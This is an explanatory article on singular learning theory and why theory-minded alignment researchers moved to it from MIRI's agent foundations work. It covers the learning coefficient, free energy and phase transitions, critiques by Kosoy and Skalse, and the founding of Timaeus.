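# Singular learning theory as a destination for theory-minded alignment researchers

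## What agent foundations set out to do, and why theorists looked for other work

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics, developed by Sumio Watanabe, that describes how models such as neural networks learn from data. Since 2023 it has become one of the main research areas for mathematically minded researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. An earlier group of such researchers was centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They worked on agent foundations, a mathematical theory of agents and minds meant as groundwork for alignment. MIRI cut that programme back over several years and parted with its last team in 2024. Researchers disagree about whether the newer work pursues the same aims.

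### The questions

In MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) named three challenges in building a machine smarter than people. The machine must reliably pursue the goals it has, someone must specify good goals formally, and the machine must cooperate with programmers who correct its design, because early versions will contain mistakes. The text is also known as the 2017 agenda, after the year set for its reissue as a book chapter. According to a later note in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), it was retitled to help distinguish it from a second agenda.

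Soares and Fallenstein used the history of computer chess to argue for theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe reasoned that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Claude Shannon's 1950 description of an ideal player, which searches the tree of possible moves and backtracks, showed how a machine could choose one. Nobody can build the full tree, but Shannon gave programmers an exact procedure to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same for general intelligence. They granted that application often comes before theory, but held that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can be fatal.

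In *Embedded Agency*, the MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019) later regrouped the agenda's problems under the idea that a real agent is part of its world, smaller than it, and made of the same stuff. Standard theories picture a rational agent as being like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game, acts on it only through a controller and can hold all of it in mind. The paper's main example of such an agent was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every environment that a computer could simulate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so it is always bigger than the worlds it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant divided the problems that embedded agents face into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

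Decision theory concerns how such an agent should choose. Suppose it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It has to work out what would happen if it took each one. But an agent that knows its own program may be able to prove which bill it will take, and assuming that it takes the other bill then leads to a contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant described a simple agent that fails because of this problem. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "taking the $5 yields x, and taking the $10 yields y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10.

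Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. P would then be true, because the agent does get $5 and, in logic, an if-then statement counts as true when its condition is false. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result, any system that can prove this can also prove P. Given enough time to search, the agent finds that proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant took the example as a sign that nobody can yet state what it means to consider an action one will not take, though they did not expect real machines to lose money this way.

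Embedded world-models are models of a world that contains the modeller. Bayesian learning, the standard account, starts with a collection of possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. But an agent smaller than its world cannot represent even one possible world in full, and its beliefs can change the world they describe. For example, if the builders of an unfinished road will see any map of its final route and deliberately build a different route, no such map can be correct.

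The problem of robust delegation is how to trust a successor, or any system more capable than oneself. A driver going to a new city plans the route but not every step, and trusts a later self to work out the rest. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to formalize that trust, so that an agent could rely on its successor to pursue its goals without predicting what the successor would do. In existing models, agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, again because of Löb's theorem. If they instead trust their future selves without a reason, they may put a task off forever, since they can always leave it for later.

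Subsystem alignment is about goal-seeking parts that arise inside a system without anyone intending them. A search for something that makes good pizza may find something that enjoys kneading dough. As long as kneading leads to pizza, the two goals give the same results and the search can't distinguish them. Evolution is a real example, since it selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things.

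Demski and Garrabrant used a toy problem to show why testing gives weak protection here. Suppose a program should print only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1s for an enormously long time and then print a 0. The time needed to be certain from observation alone that a program is safe grows with the program's length faster than any computable function. Checking would be easy for someone who could read the program. Much of the later interest in the internal structure of neural networks rests on the same idea.

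### Results, and their distance from trained networks

The programme did produce theorems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, such as about 10% to the claim that a given remote digit of π is a 7. It treats probabilities as market prices and ensures that no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can earn unbounded profits from them. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defined an idealised device that agents can consult to model a world containing other agents like themselves. The device answers questions about machines equipped with the same device, and avoids paradox by answering some of them at random.

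Researchers in the field acknowledged the limits of both results. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes resources, does not make decisions, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run. Agents built on reflective oracles need unlimited computing power. Ten years later, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extended the mathematics but still described the assumption that all players share one oracle as hard to justify.

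Neither result is about neural networks, the systems that came to dominate AI in the same years. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters. Text or an image goes in as a list of numbers, the network combines them in ways that the parameters fix, and a prediction comes out. The loss measures how bad the predictions are, on average, over the training data. Training usually begins with random parameters and lowers the loss in small steps. At each step a computer works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly, then moves all of them a little way downhill. This is gradient descent:

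θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes and η for the step size. For example, suppose a network with one parameter w predicts y = wx, and its only training example has input x = 1 and target y = 2. The squared-error loss is (w − 2)². At w = 0 the loss is 4 and the slope is −4, so a step of size 0.1 moves w to 0.4 and reduces the loss to 2.56. Further steps bring w arbitrarily close to 2.

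Engineers choose a large language model's architecture, data and loss, and gradient descent sets its billions of parameters. The resulting model works, but it comes with no description of how. Gradient descent is therefore the sort of search that Demski and Garrabrant worried about. But their argument applies to any powerful search through any rich space, so it doesn't help predict which networks gradient descent tends to find, or when in training an unwanted goal might form.

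### What theorists found wanting

Researchers in the field were open about this distance. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), writing as MIRI's executive director, called MIRI's goal "deconfusion", the ability to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. He admitted that outsiders would have to judge progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. *Deconfusion*, a page on a wiki about agent foundations, acknowledges that the attempt to define the right formal objects "hasn't succeeded yet".

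Alex Altair, an independent researcher who began in 2022, wrote in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that he wanted a mathematical formulation of what an agent is, comparable to the one Newton's *Principia* gave for moving bodies. He saw no sense in training neural networks himself, though he used possible applications in machine learning as a guide, and he expected even incremental results to take years. One reader asked how anyone would know whether the progress was real. Another answered that pressure for quick feedback drives people towards easy problems, and that Einstein needed about ten years to turn an early puzzle about light into a theory. Demski and Garrabrant had defended the work similarly, saying that it relates to most alignment research as science relates to engineering. The defence is reasonable, but it offers little help to a young mathematician who has to choose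 a line of work now.

Jobs were also scarce. Before 2018, by Soares's account, MIRI could speed up its research only by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician whose taste in problems closely matched its own. One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update guessed that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever formed an original approach to alignment. Funding came from few sources. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) lists $4.38 million that year from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. By then, most of MIRI's effort went to projects other than agent foundations.

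### MIRI's retreat

According to its 2024 update, MIRI began focusing on agent foundations in 2013 and first turned away from it in 2017, when "engineering-heavy" research became its main effort. MIRI's *New paper* (July 2016) had announced a second agenda, on advanced machine-learning systems, that was to take about half of MIRI's research time. But Soares described the 2017 research directions as partly a search for new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent. Work on agent foundations continued alongside them. A theorist who expected powerful AI to come from gradient descent, and wanted to understand what it produces, would have found neither programme a close fit.

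In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He was referring to the research directions of 2017, not to agent foundations. The same update named two pieces of theory as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year: Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which treat the line between agent and environment as something to derive, and infra-Bayesianism, in which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel model reasoning when the true world may not be among the reasoner's hypotheses. The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it. In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research.

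The next year, MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown steadily more doubtful that such work could yield significant results in the time that rapid AI progress would leave. MIRI's leaders considered keeping the group under its legal umbrella with separate restricted funding, but decided against it. Their stated objection was to the pace of the work, and they did not reject its research questions.

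A reader of the newsletter objected that a pause in AI development, which MIRI now campaigned for, is useful only if someone spends the time on problems like these, and asked how Garrabrant and Demski would support themselves. In August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured funding. Both have since joined a new agent foundations team at the nonprofit Resolution (Gillen, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*).

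Theorists had begun to look elsewhere before MIRI's agent foundations team closed. The nonprofit Timaeus was founded in October 2023, eight months before the team left MIRI, to apply SLT to alignment. Its first recruits chose it while MIRI still employed theorists, and there they could work on the mathematics of the networks that gradient descent actually produces.

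## What singular learning theory says about neural networks

SLT describes a Bayesian learner, whose model has adjustable parameters w. Each setting of w assigns probabilities to possible data. The learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over all the settings. After seeing n examples, it has shifted probability towards the settings that predicted them well, and the new distribution is the posterior. The loss L(w) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the setting w gave to what actually happened. Language models train on the same kind of loss, but by gradient descent, which adjusts a single setting of w to reduce the loss and keeps no posterior. Watanabe's theory describes how the posterior changes as n grows, in models where many settings of w make the same predictions.

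### Where classical statistics breaks down

Many standard theorems about learning from data assume that different parameter settings give different predictions and that any slight change in the parameters changes the predictions. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, described these two conditions to Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) states the second condition in terms of the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the predictions respond to a slight parameter change in each direction. A model that meets both conditions is regular, and any other model is singular.

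A regular model has one best setting, w*. Near w*, the excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) is shaped like a bowl and can be written, in suitable coordinates, as a sum of d squares, one for each parameter. As the number of data points n grows, the posterior becomes a bell curve around w* whose width shrinks like 1/√n. This approximation leads to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which selects the model with the lowest value of nL + (d/2) log n. Every parameter adds the same penalty, whether or not it is useful.

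Neural networks meet neither condition. *Singular Information Geometry* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2021) gives the example of a network with two parameters, f(x) = a·tanh(bx), where tanh is an S-shaped curve through the origin. The output is 0 for every x if either a or b is 0. The parameter settings that compute the zero function therefore form two crossing lines, which no bell curve around a single point can describe.

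Larger networks have the same kind of freedom in many forms. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. Neither does doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron, which passes positive signals on unchanged and blocks negative ones, and halving the weights out of it. Murfet called these symmetries "boring" because they exist almost everywhere in parameter space and a theorist could more or less divide them out. Other freedoms exist only at certain settings. For example, if a neuron's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any value without affecting the output. Different ways of solving a task leave different amounts of this freedom, and a parameter count doesn't capture that difference.

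### The learning coefficient

Watanabe replaced the count of parameters with a measure of volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of all settings whose excess loss is below a small tolerance ε, weighted by the prior. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT. The multiplicity m is a whole number, and c is a constant. In a regular model, the settings with K below ε fill a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Therefore λ = d/2, which gives the BIC's penalty as a special case.

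Two examples, each with two parameters ranging from −1 to 1, show the difference. The first is K = w1² + w2², a regular bowl. The settings with K below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1.

Now take K = w1²·w2². The tanh network has this shape near the origin when the right answer is always zero, since tanh(bx) is close to bx for small b and the squared error is then proportional to a²b². In the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive, K is below ε when w1·w2 is below √ε. For w1 between 0 and √ε, every w2 qualifies, which gives an area of √ε. For larger w1, w2 must be below √ε/w1, and integrating that gives √ε · ½ ln(1/ε). The four quarters together have area

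4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

| Tolerance ε | Area for w1² + w2² | Area for w1²·w2² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 | 710 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 | 10,000 |

Both models have two parameters, but good settings are far easier to find in the second, and the gap widens as ε shrinks. Wang and Murfet describe λ as the number of bits of information a learner needs to get from a nearly correct setting to one with half the excess loss. In the regular bowl, each halving of ε halves the area, so it takes one bit. In the second example, the number of bits approaches one half, but the logarithm makes it do so slowly. At ε = 0.0001 it is still about 0.41.

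A network's loss usually has many low regions of different quality. The local learning coefficient (LLC) applies the same definition to the neighbourhood of one of them. Murfet gave Filan a simple example with ten parameters. If the excess loss near one solution is a sum of ten squares, its LLC is 5. If the excess loss near another solution is a sum of eight squares, the parameters can move in two directions without changing the loss, and the LLC is 4. A solution with a lower LLC has more room for its parameters to change without raising the loss much, and is simpler in SLT's sense.

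### Where algebraic geometry comes in

Counting free directions is not always enough to find λ. For example, the zero set of K = (w2² − w1³)² is a curve with a sharp point at the origin. λ is 1/2 along the smooth parts of the curve but 5/12 at the sharp point. A theorem about singularities that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964 guarantees that such numbers exist and provides a general method for computing them.

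Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities implies that new coordinates can give such a shape a simple form. In these coordinates, written u, the excess loss K is a product of even powers, u1^(2k1) · u2^(2k2) and so on, up to a factor that never vanishes. The change of coordinates stretches volume by a similar product, with powers h1, h2 and so on. Each coordinate that appears in K gives a fraction (h + 1)/(2k). The learning coefficient λ is the smallest of these fractions, and the multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates that share it at one point. Since every h and k is a whole number, λ is rational. The argument requires K to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point.

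Of the earlier examples, K = w1²·w2² already has the right form, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both coordinates. Both fractions are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For the bowl, substituting w1 = u and w2 = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²) and scales area by a factor of |u|. With k = 1 and h = 1, the fraction is 2/2, so λ = 1, as before.

For mathematicians, this link is much of the attraction. *Singular learning theory* (Pepin Lehalleur, 2024) introduces the subject as singularity theory applied to Bayesian statistics, and *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) advertised "surprisingly deep connections" between algebraic geometry and learning. Geometers can use skills they already have, and plenty of well-defined problems remain because exact values of λ are hard to find. Murfet recalled that much of the earlier theory had advanced by one PhD student computing the coefficient of one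 model. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) invited mathematicians to ask which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data. SLT gives a precise answer for a Bayesian learner.

### The free energy formula and phase transitions

The total posterior weight of a region of parameter space is the integral of exp(−nL(w)) over that region, weighted by the prior. Its negative logarithm is the free energy F, a term from physics, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability.

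The volume formula gives an estimate of F. Around the region's best setting w*, the sum equals exp(−nL(w*)) times the sum of exp(−nK(w)). Settings with K well above 1/n add almost nothing to the second sum, so it is roughly the volume V(1/n), which shrinks like n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n

There are smaller corrections, including −(m − 1) log log n. Watanabe's full proof also deals with the difference between the loss on n examples and the loss averaged over all possible data.

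The first term penalises error in proportion to n, while the second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly. If two regions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower λ, which Wang and Murfet call internal model selection. A region's overall size affects only the constant part of F, as Murfet explained in a 2023 reply to a critic, so the second term is not a preference for large, flat regions. The λ term measures how much more information it takes to keep refining a setting that is already nearly right.

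Suppose a model has a simple region A with λ = 10 and a complex region B with λ = 15, and that B's loss is lower by 0.01. Ignoring the smaller corrections, the difference in free energy is

F_A − F_B = 0.01n − 5 log n

At n = 1,000 this is 10 − 34.5, or −24.5, and almost all the posterior is in A. At n = 10,000 it is 100 − 46.1, or 53.9, and almost all the posterior is in B. The two regions have equal posterior probability at about n = 4,170. The odds are about ten to one for A at n = 3,900 and about ten to one for B by n = 4,430. The learner moves from one kind of solution to another within about 500 examples, although nothing unusual happened in the data. SLT calls such a shift a phase transition. In a regular model, the posterior only tightens around the same point.

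The learning coefficient also governs how well the learner predicts. After n examples, the expected loss of a Bayesian learner on a new example is about L(w*) + λ/n. A regular model with a million parameters has λ = 500,000, so with 50,000 examples the formula gives an excess loss, λ/n, of 10, which is too high for useful prediction. If a singular model of the same size had λ = 1,000, it would be 0.02.

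This result is closely related to the free energy formula, because the free energy equals the total loss a learner would have accumulated by predicting each example before seeing it, and λ/1 + λ/2 + … + λ/n is roughly λ log n. In the example with two regions, B predicts better than A from about n = 500, where 5/n falls below 0.01. But the posterior depends on total loss, and B doesn't make up its early losses until about n = 4,170.

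### Estimating the coefficient in a trained network

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large language model, so researchers estimate the LLC around the solution that training has found. They sample settings near the trained solution w*, giving each setting w a weight proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)), where L_n is the loss on n training examples. They then calculate

λ̂ = nβ · (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n

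Here E[L_n(w)] is the average loss of the sampled settings. The formula works because, if the volume with excess loss below ε grows like ε^λ, the average excess loss under this weighting is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ leaves λ. For example, when K = w², the sampled values of w follow a bell curve in which w² averages 1/(2nβ), so the formula returns 1/2. The choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe's work on estimating the free energy from samples. It spreads the samples more widely than the ordinary posterior, where β is 1.

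The sampling usually relies on stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient descent. Starting from w*, each step is

w_new = w − (η/2) · [nβ∇L_n(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise

The first term in the brackets pushes the setting towards lower loss, and the second pulls it back towards w*. The noise keeps it from settling. In practice, the computer estimates the slope from a small random batch of data instead of all n examples. After many steps, the researcher averages the losses along the path. With n = 10,000, β is about 0.109 and nβ about 1,086. If the trained network has a loss of 2.00 and the samples average 2.01, the estimate is about 10.9.

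The estimate depends on choices that the theory does not determine. If the pull γ is too strong, the samples stay too close to w* and the estimate is too low, but if it is too weak, they may move into the region around another solution.

Murfet told Filan that he had at first been extremely pessimistic about estimating LLCs in large models, because nobody can accurately sample a big network's full posterior. The estimates turned out better than he expected for deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices together and have no nonlinear steps. Miki Aoyagi had derived exact coefficients for these networks, so the estimates could be checked. Zach Furman and Edmund Lau tested SGLD on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters and got fairly accurate values.

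Murfet pointed out that deep linear networks are less degenerate than real ones, and the exact λ for a language model is unknown. He thought that the absolute values estimated for language models were probably wrong, and trusted changes in the estimate during training more than its level. Wang and Murfet later added indirect evidence for relative values, which can be good enough to rank two solutions even if the estimates of λ are inaccurate. In a small experiment, they used estimated LLCs to choose training data that would favour one of two competing algorithms, and the share of networks that learned each algorithm shifted as predicted.

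The size of n is a further difficulty. λ is defined in the limit as a tolerance shrinks to zero, while the sampler explores losses at a scale of about 1/(nβ), roughly 0.001 in the example above. Dmitry Vaintrob argued in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that SLT is exact once n is large enough, but that networks have so many parameters that its errors at realistic n could be enormous, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters. Murfet held in 2023 that only experiments could settle how large n must be. The formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in toy networks, but he left open whether it would for language models. An LLC estimate for a large model is therefore best read as a measure of slack at a particular scale, which may or may not be close to Watanabe's λ.

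### Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference

Vanessa Kosoy, who co-developed infra-Bayesianism, reviewed the founding post of developmental interpretability, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023). She called the programme one of the most interesting in alignment, but said that SLT lacked two key pieces. The first is an account of how ideal Bayesian inference relates to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates each slope from a random batch of data. The second is an account of what makes neural network architectures special among singular models.

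The first gap affects what a phase transition means. In SLT, the whole posterior moves from one region of parameter space to another as n, the number of examples the learner has seen, grows. In training, a single setting of the parameters moves through the loss landscape step by step. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that a training run resembles a single particle, for which physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition. They still conjectured that most abrupt changes in training are phase transitions in SLT's sense, because the geometry of the loss landscape shapes both processes.

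Deep linear networks provide some support for this. When training starts from small parameters, these networks tend to find a crude low-rank approximation (one with few independent components) and then add components one at a time. Murfet told Filan that this matches SLT's picture of a learner that moves to more complex regions once the gain in accuracy justifies them, but he said that extending the pattern to networks in general is a big leap.

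Later work has narrowed the gap a little. In *Almost Bayesian* (2026), Hennick and De Baerdemacker modelled the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which degenerate parts of the landscape strongly affect the movement. They found that, under reasonable training settings, the long-run distribution of SGD within a local region, if it has one, is effectively a tempered Bayesian posterior. Tempering changes how sharply the posterior favours low loss, and their version also accounts for how easily SGD can reach different places. The result is encouraging for LLC estimates, which are also local. It does not predict which region a training run will end up in, as the example of regions A and B would require.

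*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) approaches the problem through the noise in SGD. Because each batch is a random sample, SGD cannot detect differences in loss below a certain size, which depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Directions that change the loss by less than this are effectively flat for the optimizer, even if not exactly flat. The post calls such places "pseudo-singularities". If they behave like real singularities, SLT's reasoning could apply to ordinary training even where the theory's exact degeneracies are missing.

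None of this is a theorem connecting the two processes across a whole training run. Wang and Murfet wrote in 2026 that the match between SGD and the posterior "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem". As a way forward, Kosoy suggested replacing ideal inference with a practical sampling method that approaches it over time, and looking for a geometric quantity that controls how long the method takes, as λ controls how many examples are needed.

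### Which functions count as simple

Joar Skalse, who had researched generalisation in neural networks, made a different objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). He argued that SLT does not explain why networks generalise, meaning why they do well on data they have not seen. He did not object to treating networks as Bayesian, since he considered SGD similar enough to Bayesian sampling in practice.

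A polynomial with 500,000 free coefficients, fitted to 50,000 points, would probably predict new points badly. Yet a neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, does well on new images. Redundant parameters alone can't explain the difference, because the same network can often fit images with random labels. It can therefore represent functions that match the training data but fail everywhere else, and something in the learning process must steer it away from them.

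Skalse understood SLT to claim that the posterior prefers regions with a low learning coefficient λ, that these regions correspond to simple functions, and that simple functions generalise. He accepted the first step as a theorem but rejected the second as a general rule. His counterexample was a model with 15 parameters that represents polynomials of degree up to four. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two others, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Given the single data point (1, 1), the natural guess is the constant function 1, but Skalse argued that x⁴ has a lower λ because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged.

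The example doesn't quite work. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes 1/2 whether or not it is zero, so λ is 5/2 for all of these polynomials. The multiplicity then breaks the tie in favour of the constant function, because it is 11 for that function and 7 for x⁴. Murfet said at the time that he wasn't sure which function had the lower λ.

But the general point is correct, and a model with one parameter shows it. Let f(x) = (1 + w³)x. At w = −1 this is the zero function, and the excess loss around it is proportional to (w + 1)², so λ = 1/2. At w = 0 it is the function x, and the excess loss is proportional to w⁶, so λ = 1/6. By SLT's measure, the function x is simpler than the zero function, purely because of how the parameter enters the formula. Murfet accepted that such models exist, but replied that λ measures how much it takes to refine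 a nearly correct setting within a given model, and that it was never meant to match Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function.

Murfet then separated two questions that people often confuse. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all. He thought SLT came close to answering this, subject to the doubts about SGD and finite n. The λ/n formula shows that a large model's generalisation error need not grow with every parameter. The second is why neural networks in particular, out of all such models, generalise on the data people care about. He said SLT had no deep explanation for this, because an answer must involve facts about neural networks and natural data that the general theory leaves out. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. The same gap is also the second missing piece that Kosoy identified.

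Murfet still thought the theory made progress on the second question. For a measure close to ordinary test error, Watanabe's theorems give

expected error ≈ L0 + (λ + ν)/n

where L0 is roughly the lowest loss available and ν, the singular fluctuation, is another quantity that depends on the model and the data. One can then ask why all three are small for neural networks on natural data. Skalse agreed that this was a real reduction but preferred to study the map from parameters to functions directly. In his account, a random setting of the parameters is exponentially more likely to give a simple function than a complex one, and SGD roughly samples from the settings that fit the data. Once someone assumes that networks favour simple functions in this way, he argued, they no longer need SLT to explain generalisation.

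Other replies tried to supply the missing link between low λ and simple functions. One gave the example of a learner four neurons wide fitting data from a network three neurons wide. The learner's spare neuron can duplicate another, with the output split between them in any proportion, or it can be switched off, which leaves its remaining weights free to vary. Data from a network with four useful neurons don't allow this freedom, so λ is lower for the simpler source. Skalse answered that this argument assumes small networks describe the world well, which is part of what needs explaining.

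Another reply pointed out that the symmetries of Skalse's polynomial model are the same everywhere, while many of those in neural networks are local. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is a line made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide along without changing the function. Simpler functions have more of these hidden joints, so their parameters have more freedom to vary without changing the function. Skalse granted that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real neural networks, but maintained that this is a fact about how networks turn parameters into functions, which SLT's theorems do not establish.

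Murfet accepted part of the blame for the confusion and said he had met people who believed SLT had already settled the second question. He and Skalse agreed that the theory was more promising for studying abrupt changes in learning. Murfet wrote that its value at that time lay in "understanding phase transitions and emergent structure" rather than in explaining generalisation.

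## How the theory reached alignment researchers, and who took it up

Murfet told Filan that when he took up SLT, the field consisted mostly of Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, largely in Japan. Shaowei Lin, who had written a PhD thesis on it in the United States, was a rare exception. Murfet had spent most of his career on algebraic geometry and its links to string theory, and then some years on logic. The success of the Go-playing program AlphaGo and an early paper on scaling laws convinced him that deep learning might have real scientific content. Scaling laws relate a network's performance to its size and data. When he first opened Watanabe's book, he thought that geometry couldn't possibly be useful for statistics and put it away, but he came back to it later.

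Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had trained in mathematics, then emailed Murfet to ask what SLT could contribute to alignment. Murfet missed the first email. When Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet answered that he didn't think the theory was useful for alignment. The alignment research that made immediate sense to him was Kosoy's and Garrabrant's, but it seemed far from statistical learning.

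He changed his mind after more reading and many conversations, especially with a former master's student, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts. His reasons for doing pure mathematics had also weakened. He had valued it as a slow collective effort in which he might bring a result forward by decades, but he now expected AI systems to produce such results in seconds for a few cents. By mid-2023 he had outlined how SLT's phase transitions might help explain how structure develops in neural networks, a proposal he later described as quite speculative at the time.

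### From online seminars to a summit

Murfet founded metauni, an online learning community that has hosted hundreds of seminars, some of them on alignment. According to a 2023 funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects, metauni produced his "SLT for Alignment Plan", the first sketch of developmental interpretability. The same proposal credits Jesse Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel with first explaining the theory's potential to alignment researchers, in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

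Hoogland wrote *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* as a trainee under Evan Hubinger in MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. In the post, he argued that networks with far more parameters than data are not really "overparametrized". A reviewer on LessWrong called it a solid introduction to an important topic, but thought it passed too quickly over ReLU networks, which are not analytic and so do not meet the conditions of Watanabe's theorems. Murfet's exchange with Skalse later in 2023 made clear that the title also overstated what the theory could do.

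The Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit followed in June 2023. In their announcement, *Singularities against the Singularity* (2023), the organisers asked only for the equivalent of an undergraduate degree in a technical subject. The first week was online, with lectures on thermodynamics, catastrophe theory, algebraic geometry and SLT, and introductions to alignment and to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Lin announced free registration and a live stream from the Topos Institute. In the second week participants met in Berkeley for research talks and a detailed study of a small network that stores more features than it has dimensions. The organisers also planned a weekend hackathon to build new tools.

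The organisers counted about 140 participants online and 40 in person. They recorded more than 30 hours of lectures and promised about 200 pages of notes. Some people came out of curiosity, including Filan, who had heard several people mention the theory and thought he could spare a week for lectures. He asks basic questions on the recordings.

At this stage the summit and the online groups mainly taught newcomers, but the subject they taught was settled. A mathematician could learn theorems that Watanabe had already proved and then turn to open problems about networks that anyone can train. Agent foundations had no equivalent, since researchers such as Altair were still looking for the right definitions.

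### What the work asked for and paid

The group began to offer paid work within months of the summit. *Open Call for Research Assistants in Developmental Interpretability* (2023) offered one to four people $17.50 an hour, or about $35,000 a year, until at least March 2024. Applicants needed no knowledge of SLT or alignment. The group preferred a skilled experimentalist who didn't know the theory to a less experienced programmer who knew some of it, though it encouraged talented theorists to apply. Assistants would get training, collaborators, a chance to publish at major conferences and perhaps a permanent job.

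Readers objected to the pay. One calculated that it was about 76% below the lowest salary Google offered a machine-learning engineer. The organisers replied that academic pay was a better comparison, that they expected to hire mostly outside the United States, and that they paid themselves even less. A doctoral student earning about $40,000 answered that a PhD at least leads to a credential employers everywhere recognise, which this group could not provide. The student had a point, but 70 people applied, and the group invited ten to interviews. The organisers had described both funding and open positions as "exceptionally scarce".

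In October 2023 the group became a nonprofit called Timaeus and announced a core team of three: Hoogland as executive director, Stan van Wingerden for operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel for strategy and outreach. Hubinger was one of two advisers. Another version of the announcement lists Murfet as research director, though he didn't leave academia until early 2025. The staff worked remotely, and much of the collaboration took place in online seminars and on a Discord server open to outsiders.

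Timaeus wanted to attract established scientists as well as students. Its founders argued that AI safety had too few senior people to supervise the young researchers entering it, and that SLT could connect the field to mathematics, physics and biology. They admitted that bringing more scientists into alignment might also speed up progress in AI capabilities. But they argued that scientists would become interested anyway as the risks grew more visible, so outreach could only affect when they started and what they worked on. This is a reasonable argument for outreach in general, but it leaves open whether better tools for understanding training would mostly help safety. Timaeus said it was still taking advice on that question.

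By February 2024 Timaeus had given talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and had run a seven-day conference in Oxford with academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. Timaeus said its bottleneck was a lack of senior researchers, and warned that it would eventually lose excellent people because it paid well below the norm in AI safety.

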